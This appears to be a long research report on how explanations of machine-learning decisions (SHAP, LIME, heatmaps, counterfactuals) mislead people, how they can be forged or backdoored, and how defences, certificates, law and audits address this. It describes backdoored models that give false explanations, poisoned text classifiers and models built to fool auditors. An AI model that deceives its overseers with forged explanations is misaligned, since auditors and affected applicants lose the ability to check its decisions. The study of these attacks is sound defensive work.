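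Sources can give readers something to check. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on the incorrect ones. Persuasive writing seems to worsen people's judgement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations but lower with explanations written to persuade.

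Explanations also have to tell people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text, but offered little new information to people judging whether a text was positive or negative, since they can usually tell by reading it. Explanations may sometimes help by prompting people to reconsider. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of how well patients understand radiology reports, found that explanations reduced errors even when the AI's recommendation was wrong, and attributes this to people monitoring their own thinking.

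Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that explanations help only modestly on average. Haag (2025) found that people performed better with explained AI advice, but that the explanations were not the main reason. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) reports effects ranging from positive to negative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. Because the tasks differ so much, these averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

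A model's loan recommendation is hard to check. A factory worker can see a missing component, but a loan officer can't tell from an application whether the person will repay. She can check that the debt cited in the explanation matches the debt in the file, but that doesn't show whether the recommendation is right or whether debt was the model's real reason for it.

### From online participants to professionals

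Online experiments are a good way to test whether a particular kind of explanation can change people's judgements, because researchers can randomly assign hundreds of people to versions that differ in one respect, as Danry and colleagues did when they added reasons to some of the verdicts. These experiments are much less useful for estimating how often a doctor or loan officer would be misled, because professionals know the subject, answer for their mistakes and may have used the same model for months.

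Studies of online participants could overstate or understate how much misleading explanations affect professionals. Online participants may pay too little attention to notice a bad explanation, and Schneider and colleagues had to exclude 60 of their 200. But a participant who skips the explanation can't be misled by it. Professionals have more knowledge with which to check an explanation, but they may have less time per case and more reason to defer to a system their employer has approved. Jabbour and colleagues' study is strong evidence that expertise alone doesn't protect people from a biased model. However, it used written cases, so the clinicians could not examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague.

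Most experiments are too short to show what people learn from explanations. A bad explanation may do lasting damage because people can learn the wrong lesson from it. In a 2025 study by Spitzer and colleagues, as summarised by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, incorrect explanations harmed people's reasoning, their knowledge of how to do the task, and their performance with the AI.

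Feedback might correct such mistakes, but *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) counts only ten studies that told participants how well they were doing. Some professionals also get little feedback at work. A loan officer, for example, eventually finds out which approved customers defaulted, but she never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid.

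## Which defences work and what they guarantee

Developers can make explanations harder to manipulate by training the model differently, or by checking inputs and averaging explanations once the model is in use. Some researchers prove that no attack of a given kind and size can succeed. These proofs give the strongest protection available, but each covers only a few of the known attacks, and an explanation can be provably stable without being faithful to the model.

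### Making the model smoother

Small changes to an input can move a gradient a long way if the model bends sharply. Softplus, a smooth replacement for the ReLU, removes the kink:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βz))

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 between z = −0.1 and z = 0.1. Over the same range, the slope of softplus rises from 0.38 to 0.62 if β = 5, and only from 0.475 to 0.525 if β = 1. According to Noppel, replacing ReLU with softplus makes the model only slightly slower to run.

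Developers can also add a term to the training loss that penalises the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. That matrix has an entry for every pair of input values, about 23 billion for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, so they have to approximate it. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, limits curvature with less computation. However, the guarantee from low curvature covers only the plain gradient. Noppel points out that it doesn't cover even a standard gradient heatmap, which is made by taking absolute values and merging the three colour channels.

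Chen and colleagues penalised unstable explanations more directly in 2019 with Robust Attribution Regularization (RAR). As Noppel describes it, the developer searches for a harmful alteration x′ of each training input x and minimises

prediction loss at x′ + λ Σᵢ |IGᵢ(x, x′)|

where IGᵢ(x, x′) is the part of the change in loss between x and x′ that Integrated Gradients attributes to feature i. The absolute values matter. If an altered loan file raises the loss by 0.3 through income and lowers it by 0.3 through debt, the loss stays the same, but the penalty is 0.6. The training therefore discourages changes in the reasons even where the prediction holds still.

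### Training on the attacks themselves

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model at every step and teach it the right answer for the altered inputs. Noppel's explanation-aware version also teaches it the right explanation:

loss = prediction loss at x′ + λ × D(g(f, x′), g(f₀, x))

Here f₀ is the model before the defence, and D measures the distance between two explanations. He tested this on CIFAR-10 classifiers explained with Grad-CAM, against attackers who could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attackers had full access to the defended network and tuned their attack to it. They tried to make the heatmap look like a square, and seven people judged sample heatmaps to set how close a match counted as success. Attacks on undefended networks succeeded almost every time.

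The table shows how the defended networks performed, depending on which attacks Noppel used for training. The ranges cover training with and without a particular target heatmap.

| Attacks used in training | Fooled by prediction-preserving attack | Fooled by dual attack | Correct predictions under dual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the prediction only | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Explanation-preserving | 0% | 0% | 37% |
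| Prediction-preserving | 99–100% | 97–100% | 0% |
| Dual | 1–2% | 1% | 26–28% |

Training on prediction-preserving attacks failed to protect the heatmaps even against attacks of the same kind. It also left the predictions unprotected, which is unsurprising because those attacks never produce a wrong prediction to learn from. The heatmap failure is harder to explain, and Noppel reports that he searched for better settings and found none. RAR, adapted to Grad-CAM, failed in the same way as the version in the table. However, a variant built on TRADES, another form of adversarial training, cut the fooling rate to 3% or less.

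Ordinary adversarial training, which ignores explanations, worked at least as well as the explanation-aware versions. All three ordinary methods that Noppel tried reduced the fooling rate of prediction-preserving attacks to 0%. They took 91 to 96 seconds per pass through the training data. The explanation-aware versions took about 600, mainly because forging a heatmap takes many more search steps than changing a label. Noppel concludes that the extra effort currently brings little or no benefit, but doesn't establish why. He trained the ordinary methods for more passes, so longer training might help the explanation-aware ones.

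The protection also extended to heatmaps the developer hadn't prepared for. Networks trained against a heatmap covering the left half of the image resisted one covering the right half, and vice versa. But explanation-aware training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5 to 21 percentage points, from about 92%. Predictions were also still fairly easy to change, as even the best network in the table misclassified 63% of the images under a dual attack.

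Two other defences, CRC and ATEX, train on randomly chosen alterations instead of the worst ones, and neither stopped the attacks. Neither was faster than ordinary adversarial training, with CRC taking 120 seconds per pass and ATEX 757. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both, because their inventors designed them mainly for gradients and Noppel had to borrow ATEX's settings from a different network. The results still fit the general pattern that stability under random noise is weak evidence of stability against an attacker who searches for the worst case.

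### Checking inputs and averaging explanations

A deployed system can inspect each input before explaining it. Some detectors look for unusual activations inside the network, and some cleaning methods use a generative model to redraw the image without the attacker's noise. Noppel expects those that don't rely on explanations to work against forged explanations too, because forging an explanation takes at least as large a change as forging a prediction. But nobody seems to have built a cleaning method for this purpose, and an attacker who knows the generative model can attack it as well. Adding noise to every input failed against Noppel's backdoors. The network's accuracy began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, but the trigger kept working until about 2.5.

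SmoothGrad smooths the explanation without changing the prediction. In the sine-wave example from the section on changed inputs, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 shrinks the swing in the gradient for y from ±1 to about ±0.011, so an attacker can barely change the explanation by moving y slightly.

An attacker who controls the model can include this averaging in the attack. When Noppel applied SmoothGrad, with 50 noisy copies, to a backdoor designed for plain gradients, the forged heatmap became only slightly less accurate. He then trained a backdoor against SmoothGrad itself, and the forged heatmap was closer to its target than in the corresponding attack on plain gradients, at a distance of 0.011 compared with 0.120. Heo and colleagues had found SmoothGrad hard to manipulate, so the difficulty evidently depends on the attack. A defence tested only against attackers who don't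 know about it may offer very little protection. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) reports that its model's built-in explanations changed less than LIME's under attack, but adds that this doesn't establish robustness against attackers who adapt.

Rieger and Hansen proposed averaging the results of several explanation methods. Suppose three methods each give postcode a score of 0.8, and an attacker forces one of them to 0. The average is still 0.53, so the attack doesn't hide the postcode's influence. Baniecki and Biecek show an example in which an altered image distorts the Guided Backpropagation explanation but has much less effect on the average. However, some of that resistance may be worthless, because Rieger and Hansen's average includes Guided Backpropagation, which hardly depends on the model.

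Averaging explanations from several methods works only while a forgery made for one method fails on the others. Noppel trained a backdoor to forge plain gradients, and its explanations came within 0.12 of the target on that method but were off by 1.5 or more on Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. When he trained one network against all three methods, its explanations came within 0.05 of the target on each. The auditor's best protection is therefore to keep the choice of methods secret, since an attacker can't prepare for every possible method.

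Another defence removes from the explanation the directions in which real data never vary. The term c × (tax − 0.2 × income) from the section on changed inputs makes the bank's gradient 0.01 − 0.2c for income and c for tax. Since tax is always 20% of income, real applicants differ only along the direction (1, 0.2). Projecting the gradient onto that direction gives 0.0096 for income and 0.0019 for tax, whatever c is. Noppel notes that this defence relies only on the data, so in principle it also works when somebody has manipulated the model. The auditor needs a trustworthy dataset to estimate those directions, and estimating them is much harder for photographs than for a loan file.

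### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that an explanation can't change by more than a stated amount, as long as the input changes by less than a stated amount. The simplest kind relies on the fact that a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and the gradient is constant within each piece. If a model's only kink is at an income of 50, an applicant's income of 40 can change by less than 10 without affecting the gradient. In a real network, the nearest kink is usually far closer. The certificate also doesn't cover other explanation methods.

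Randomized smoothing covers more explanation methods. It computes the explanation for many noisy copies of the input and combines the results. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, which limits how much the combined explanation can change. Noppel describes work by Levine, Singla and Feizi that guarantees, with high probability, how many of the most important features stay the same. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) simplify each heatmap before smoothing it, then prove which pixels keep their label of important or unimportant. Their procedure works with any attribution method, and they tested it with 12 on five ImageNet classifiers.

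The guarantee applies to the smoothed heatmap, not to the one the original method would have produced. It also covers only changes up to a certain total (L2) size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by 8 out of 255, which is hard to see, has a size of about 12. A certificate for changes up to size 1 would not cover that attack.

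Explanations based on training examples are also hard to certify. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) computes a range for each training example's influence that holds for every training distribution within a set distance of the real one. If one example's influence lies between 2 and 3 and another's between 4 and 5, their order is certain. With the usual measure of distance, the ranges for deep networks were so wide that no pair could be ordered. The ranges were wide because the calculation divides by the variance of the network's internal features, and some of those variances are tiny. The paper proposes a measure of distance that cancels this effect.

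Nearly all such guarantees concern attacks that keep the prediction and change the explanation. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, say this of earlier work, including that of Lin and colleagues (2023), and prove the first guarantee against explanation-preserving attacks. It applies to classifiers that decide by vote. The system makes many copies of a text, each with only k of its d words visible, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. A word's score is

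αᵢ = (1/d) × (share of the copies containing word i that voted for the winning label)

Suppose a text has five words and each copy shows only one of them. All five copies vote "harmless". To change the result, an attacker has to replace at least three words so that their copies vote "harmful". If the attacker replaces three, each of those words scores 0.2 and the other two score 0. The attacker can't hide the replaced words from the explanation, because the votes that change the label also produce the scores.

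When each copy contains more words, the votes overlap and the guarantee weakens. Wang and Jia calculate what share of the replaced words is guaranteed to appear among the highest-scoring ones. That share falls as the attacker replaces more words and rises as the explanation lists more. In tests with a backdoor in a film-review classifier, the five highest-scoring words included 89% of the trigger words, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison favours the new method because Wang and Jia computed the Shapley values for the underlying classifier instead of the vote. Computing them for the vote would have taken around a million queries per text.

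Computing the scores takes almost no extra computation for anyone who already uses such a voting system, but the system itself classifies about 1,000 copies of each text. The proof doesn't apply to ordinary classifiers, and it covers attacks that alter the input but not those that alter the explanation software.

### Requirements that conflict

Noppel and Wressnegger organised definitions of robustness into a hierarchy. Each definition specifies which pairs of inputs to compare and how similar their explanations must be. It can cover all pairs, only pairs whose inputs are within a distance ϵ of each other, only pairs with the same predicted class, or only pairs that meet both conditions. The explanations may have to be identical, differ by at most a fixed amount, or differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs.

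A limit on how fast explanations change as the input changes also limits how much they can differ between nearby inputs. If explanations differ by at most K times the distance between their inputs, and K is 10, then inputs at most 0.03 apart have explanations that differ by at most 0.3. The reverse doesn't hold, because explanations that stay within 0.3 of each other can still jump by 0.3 between two almost identical inputs. Certifying individual inputs also doesn't necessarily certify the whole system, since there may be no single distance that works around every input.

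More seriously, protection against one attacker can help another. To stop a dual attack, a defender might require that

if d(x, x′) ≤ ϵ, then D(g(f, x), g(f, x′)) ≤ 0.1

whatever the predictions are. But this gives an explanation-preserving attacker exactly what they want, an explanation that still looks normal after the prediction has changed. To expose that attacker, the defender would need the explanation to change noticeably with the class:

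if d(x, x′) ≤ ϵ and the classes differ, then D(g(f, x), g(f, x′)) ≥ 0.5

No system can meet both requirements if two of its inputs are within ϵ of each other but on opposite sides of a decision boundary, and almost every classifier has such inputs. The defender could apply the first requirement only to inputs of the same class, but that would help a dual attacker who merely wants a different explanation.

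The second requirement can also force an explanation to be wrong. The bank's linear model has the same gradient for applicants who score 0.499 and 0.501, and this is correct even though the bank refuses one and approves the other.

Comparing only inputs with the same class still ignores differences in probability. A model can assign one input to a class with a probability of 0.51 and a similar input with 0.99, and its explanations for the two probably should differ. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that current definitions of robustness largely ignore such differences in output, so weaknesses of the network are counted against the explanation method. They propose a new definition of similar inputs and a generative model to produce them.

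### Perfectly stable and unfaithful

Suppose a bank that refuses people by postcode uses the method from the first section that answers "debt" for every applicant. Then

D(g(f, x), g(f, x′)) = 0 for all x and x′

This explanation meets every stability requirement in the hierarchy, even with K = 0. No change to the input changes the explanation, so a certificate of its stability would be mathematically correct for input changes of any size. Yet the explanation is false for every applicant, and it would stay the same even if the bank replaced its model.

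Training for stability can lead a network to this result. Noppel observes that methods such as RAR compare the explanations of original and altered inputs within the network being trained. A network that gives the same heatmap for every image reduces that part of the loss to zero. His own loss prevents this by comparing the network's explanations with those from before the defence. He also measured how far the heatmaps of unaltered images had moved. For ordinary adversarial training, they moved by at most 0.047 on average, which is fairly small given that a heatmap counted as fooled only if it was within 0.084 of the square. But if the original heatmaps were unfaithful, a network does well on this check by keeping them that way.

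A constant explanation can be faithful, as it is for the bank's linear model, whose gradient is the same for everyone. Stability alone can't show whether a constant explanation is faithful, which is why Dembinsky and colleagues list fidelity (faithfulness) and continuity (stability) as separate criteria.

### Proving which model produced the explanation

None of these defences stops a bank from explaining a different model from the one it uses. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with cryptography. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision it then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model without revealing anything else about the weights.

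The bank also can't rerun LIME until it gets a convenient answer. The random samples depend on one number that the bank committed to in advance and another that the customer sends, so neither side controls them. The proof covers the model's prediction for each sample and the fit of the linear surrogate. It shows that the surrogate's error is close to a value that no surrogate can get below, which is faster than repeating the fitting. If the error is 10.02 and no surrogate can get below 10.00, the bank's surrogate has an error within 0.02 of the lowest possible.

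On three credit and income datasets, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it 0.12 seconds, which would be acceptable for a loan decision. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units and the random forests five or six trees, so the experiments don't show that the method is practical for large models.

Yadav and colleagues state that their system can't stop a bank from training a model to give innocuous explanations. For example, the bank could commit to the model described in the section on LIME and SHAP, which applies a biased rule to real files and a harmless one to LIME's artificial copies. LIME would give the applicant's group a weight of zero, and the proof would correctly confirm that this is LIME's output for the committed model. Ruling this out would at least require a further proof of how the bank trained the model. The cryptography therefore protects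 against a bank that switches models or invents results, but not against LIME's own errors.

### Attacks without a tested defence

Defences are most lacking against manipulated models. Noppel found only one designed for explanation-aware backdoors, in which the recipient of a model replaces its batch-normalisation layers (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024). Nobody has shown that it works against an attacker who expects the replacement. Fang and Choromanska tried several defences developed for ordinary backdoors, and not all of them succeeded.

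Noppel knows of no checks for poisoned training data that are designed to catch attacks on explanations. Some existing checks use explanations to find suspicious examples, so an attacker who can forge the explanations might get past them. The composite attack combines a poisoned model with a perturbation of each input. A good input filter could remove the perturbation and restore the heatmap, but the trigger might still change the prediction.

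Noppel also found no thorough work on detecting models that predict correctly but give false explanations, such as the networks that Heo and colleagues fine-tuned to swap the heatmaps of two classes. Some detectors for ordinary backdoors look for the class that a trigger makes the model predict, so they have nothing to find in a model whose predictions are all correct.

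## How much weight explanations can bear in high-stakes decisions

Lenders, hospitals and security teams already act on explanations, even though the defences against forged ones are incomplete. Lenders often have to, because the law requires them to give reasons.

### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled that the company had not properly explained her score or why it couldn't, but the company told her nothing more. A Vienna court responsible for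 enforcing the ruling then asked the Court of Justice what information the company owed her.

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, including which of her data the company used. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

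The judges did less to ensure that CK could check the explanation. The Vienna court's expert had wanted her to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice didn't make this list the standard. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to show that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A judge may therefore be able to verify an explanation that its recipient can't. In August 2026, the European Parliament was still considering a draft law that would amend the GDPR, as Kowalski (2026) notes in *AI Act*.

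Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final choice. Someone who is significantly affected, and who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. These systems include those used for credit scoring and emergency patient triage, but not ordinary medical diagnosis. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so many refused borrowers would still rely on the GDPR.

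By its wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, notes that duties the amendments don't address keep their original dates, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 before the classification takes effect. Even then, a bank's existing credit model could stay outside the Act for years, because the Act will cover systems already in use by that date only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

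In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. These reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, said in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that lenders have this duty even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons. The CFPB (2023) added that a lender can't tick a reason on the official sample form if that reason is inaccurate.

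The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's page on *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the underlying law or regulation, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, in the trade publication National Mortgage Professional, reports that the bureau issued a new circular on 5 May 2026, which again holds lenders that use complex algorithms responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons.

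### Whether post-hoc explanations can meet these duties

Both legal systems require faithful explanations, since they refer to what the lender "actually" applied or considered. A surrogate that agrees with the bank's model on 90% of decisions describes a different procedure, so it seems a poor way to meet either duty. A counterfactual is safer because the bank can check it by running the altered file through its own model.

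But a true counterfactual can leave out the principle that matters. If the bank again has a debt limit of 5 for group 1 and 20 for group 0, telling an applicant from group 1 only about the limit of 5 hides the double standard. The European duty to reveal which data a company used helps here, because the bank would have to disclose that it used group membership. The duty helps less if the bank used postcode instead, because a postcode looks harmless in a list of data.

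American lenders can choose how to select the reasons they give for refusing credit, because the official commentary on Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method. They may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who scored at or just above the cut-off. In the bank's original model, the refused applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15. Suppose people who only just pass have an average income of 44 and an average debt of 7, which gives a score of exactly 0.5.

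| Compared with | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (income 60, debt 10) | −0.20 | −0.10 | Income |
| Those who just pass (income 44, debt 7) | −0.04 | −0.16 | Debt |

Both answers describe factors the bank scored. The letter can mention both features when there are only two, but when there are 50, the choice of comparison determines which few reasons the applicant sees. Post-hoc explanations can therefore satisfy a duty to give accurate reasons, at least for simple models, but other reasons may also be accurate and may be more useful to the applicant.

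Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is more sceptical. In its white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), the BSI accepts that explanation methods are useful for research and for improving models in industry, but calls their secure and reliable use in official assessments and digital consumer protection "questionable". It wrote the paper partly to warn the experts working out how to apply the AI Act. Silicon Saxony's *BSI white paper on the explainability of artificial intelligence published* lists disagreement between methods and susceptibility to manipulation among the problems the white paper raises. Experimental evidence supports both concerns, which matter most when the company under assessment supplies the explanation.

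### Lending, medicine and security operations

| Sector | Who produces the explanation | Who could gain by forging it | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | The lender, or a company that sells it scores | A lender that wants to hide discrimination or avoid complaints | The applicant can't contest the refusal, or works towards the wrong goal |
| Medicine | The software vendor's product, inside the hospital's system | A vendor or hospital after a mistake, or someone who alters a scan for an insurance claim | A missed disease, unnecessary treatment or a biopsy in the wrong place |
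| Security operations | The vendor or the team that built the detector | The intruder whose program or traffic the detector examines | An analyst dismisses a real attack |

Lending has the clearest conflict of interest because the bank that refuses the loan also writes the letter explaining why. The applicant has nothing to compare the letter with and may not find out for years whether its advice was good. A lender's explanation therefore deserves the least trust when it is the only evidence.

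In hospitals, where interests conflict less often, a doctor is probably more likely to misread a genuine heatmap than to be shown a forged one, as Jabbour and colleagues' experiment suggests. The harm can be severe and quick, but a doctor who doubts a heatmap can order another test, which few loan officers can do.

Security teams face attackers who create the input themselves. Someone who writes malware can adjust the file until both the verdict and the explanation look harmless, without breaking into the detector, but they need a way to test their changes, such as a copy of the model. Noppel's backdoored malware detector showed that a forged explanation can support a wrong verdict. An analyst can guard against this by running the suspicious program on an isolated computer and watching what it does.

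Little is known about how analysts respond to explanations. Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and classified 75 studies of explanations in computer security. They found that 58% aimed to help people such as analysts make decisions, but only 14% tested the explanations on users. They also showed how the designers of a network-attack detector could use explanations to find features it should not rely on. The explanations helped in some cases but could have misled the designers in others. Explanations also matter after an incident. Nadeem and colleagues note that courts don't accept a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it relates to the case.

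All the deliberate forgeries described in earlier sections were laboratory demonstrations, and none involved a lender, hospital or intruder using such an attack on real people. This is only weakly reassuring, because a good forgery looks like an ordinary explanation and the person who receives it can rarely query the model.

CK's case is the closest to a documented example. Dun & Bradstreet gave her information showing that her credit standing was very good, and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. But its actual profiling had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the information did not match the facts.

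The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't decide whether that was true. It said that the company might have failed to give her the profile it had sent to the phone operator. If the two results did differ, the company would have to explain why. The case shows that someone can receive an account that contradicts the decision about them, but not that anyone forged it. The study of Facebook's advertising explanations likewise found misleading explanations without proving intent.

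### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, she reasons, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. When the data are a table with meaningful columns, careful work often produces a simple model that performs about as well as a complicated one. For example, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as the proprietary COMPAS tool.

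She proposes that nobody use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A bank could then publish its three numbers, 0.2, 0.01 and −0.02, and any applicant could recalculate the score. No one could hide a biased rule behind a detector, because the rule would be public.

Her first argument applies fully to surrogates meant to imitate the whole model, but less to a statement such as "a debt of 5 would have led to approval", which is a single claim and can be exactly true.

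Her claim about accuracy is also harder to extend to photographs and free text, where a pixel or word means little alone. Researchers have built image classifiers that justify a label by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, but a neural network still calculates the similarity. Even a linear model can be unreadable if its columns lack meaningful names. Nadeem and colleagues found security studies that replaced feature names with numbers, which turned readable models into black boxes.

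Being able to see how a model works doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suspected the extra information had overloaded them.

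Publishing the model lets competitors copy it, which is a real commercial cost to the bank, but a regulator can read the model in confidence. For lending, where the data are usually a table, Rudin's case is strong enough that a bank using a complicated model should have to show how much accuracy it gains over a readable one. Even with a readable model, the bank would still have to choose a comparison to rank the reasons in a letter, and it could publish one model while using another.

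### Judging medical AI by its results

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient. A heatmap over part of a lung shows which area influenced the model's output, but not which feature in that area mattered. The doctor may assume it was the same sign of disease she would have looked for. They recommend rigorously testing the model's performance instead, including on patients from outside the hospital that supplied the training data. They still think explanations are useful when developers look for faults in a model.

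Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how. Trials also directly measure what patients care about, while a heatmap gives at best indirect evidence of it.

But a good average can conceal a serious failure. Suppose a pneumonia model is right for 90% of patients under 80 and for only 50% of older patients, who make up a tenth of the total. Its overall accuracy is

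0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

The hospital would have to report results for each age group separately to see the problem. This is a reason to test in more detail, and explanations can help it choose what to test. For instance, if a heatmap keeps highlighting low bone density, the hospital could check results by age.

Validation shows how often a model fails, but not whether it has failed for a particular patient. It can miss faults that appear only after a hospital changes its scanners or starts treating different patients, and it doesn't protect against a backdoor. A patient may also want reasons for a decision even if the model is usually right.

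Explanations are not a substitute for validation. A heatmap can't justify using a diagnostic model that performs badly on independent patients. If the model performs well on them, a hospital can reasonably use it without explanations, as long as it keeps measuring the results for different kinds of patient.

### One loan audit, four questions

Suppose the bank has added postcode to its model and receives 10,000 applications a year. An auditor asks whether the model discriminates. The bank replies that an applicant's group "is not an important factor" and submits a SHAP chart in which group scores zero. To decide how much weight to give this evidence, the auditor can ask whether the claim is precise, who controls the computation, whether she can check the claim by querying the model, and what happens if the claim is wrong.

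The bank's claim is imprecise because "important" could mean almost anything. The auditor replaces it with two statements she could prove false. The first is that changing only the group listed in an applicant's file never changes the decision. The second is that the bank approves people with similar incomes and debts at the same rate, regardless of group.

So far, the bank has controlled the computation by choosing SHAP and supplying the background rows and the model. The auditor takes over by drawing 400 file numbers at random from the complete list of applications and running those files herself. She also compares the results with the letters that customers received, to check whether the bank gave her the model it used for those decisions. In the EU, authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask for technical tests if a system's documentation is insufficient, but this power, like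 Article 86, depends on the system being classified as high-risk.

She can check the first statement with queries. She switches the group on all 400 files, and no decision changes. If a share p of all files were affected, the chance of seeing no change would be

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰

This falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.75%, so she can be fairly confident that group alone would change fewer than 75 of the year's 10,000 decisions.

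She compares the scores as well as the decisions. Popoola and Sheppard describe two applicants who differ only in their group and are both approved, although the model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. If switching the group lowered a score from 0.70 to 0.62, the bank would still approve the loan, but the same 0.08 drop would turn an approval at 0.55 into a refusal. In this audit, switching the group doesn't change the scores either, so SHAP's zero was correct.

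The second statement is false. Among applicants in one narrow band of income and debt, the bank approved 70% of group 0 and 61% of group 1. Postcode is the only other feature, so she reruns the refused files with different postcodes. It turns out that the bank deducts points for three postcodes, and that 30% of the applicants from there in this band would have been approved with another address. Those postcodes are home to 10% of the band's applicants from group 0 and 40% of those from group 1. The deduction therefore lowers the approval rates by

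0.1 × 30 = 3 points for group 0 and 0.4 × 30 = 12 points for group 1

The difference is 9 points, which is the entire gap.

How far to trust an explanation also depends on the harm a mistake would do. If the auditor wrongly suspects the bank, it has to answer more questions, but if she wrongly clears it, another 10,000 people go through the same system next year. A SHAP score can therefore be a good reason to open an investigation, but not to close one. If the bank tells an applicant that reducing their debt to 5 would be enough for approval, it can confirm this by querying the model once. But if the advice is wrong, or the bank changes its model in the meantime, the applicant may spend a year repaying debt only to be refused again. A regulator could prevent that by making the bank honour its advice for a fixed period.

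| Evidence | What it would establish in this audit | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's SHAP chart | Group has a score of zero for the submitted model and background rows, if the auditor can reproduce the chart | Whether the groups are treated alike, and whether the bank uses this model |
| A direct test of outcomes | The bank approves similar applicants from the two groups at different rates | Which part of the model causes the gap |
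| Full access to the model and data | Group alone rarely or never changes a decision, and the postcode deduction causes the gap | Whether customers get this model's decisions, and whether it contains hidden triggers |

This evidence doesn't show whether the deduction is justified. To judge that, the auditor would need to know whether borrowers from those postcodes repay less often than others with the same income and debt, and whether the law allows lenders to use postcodes this way.

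Even with full access, she also learns only about the cases she thinks to test. If the model approved anyone who asked for exactly $17,431, her 400 files would probably not include such a request. The comparison of real outcomes might still expose the trick if the bank used it often, because the records would show unexplained approvals for the favoured customers.
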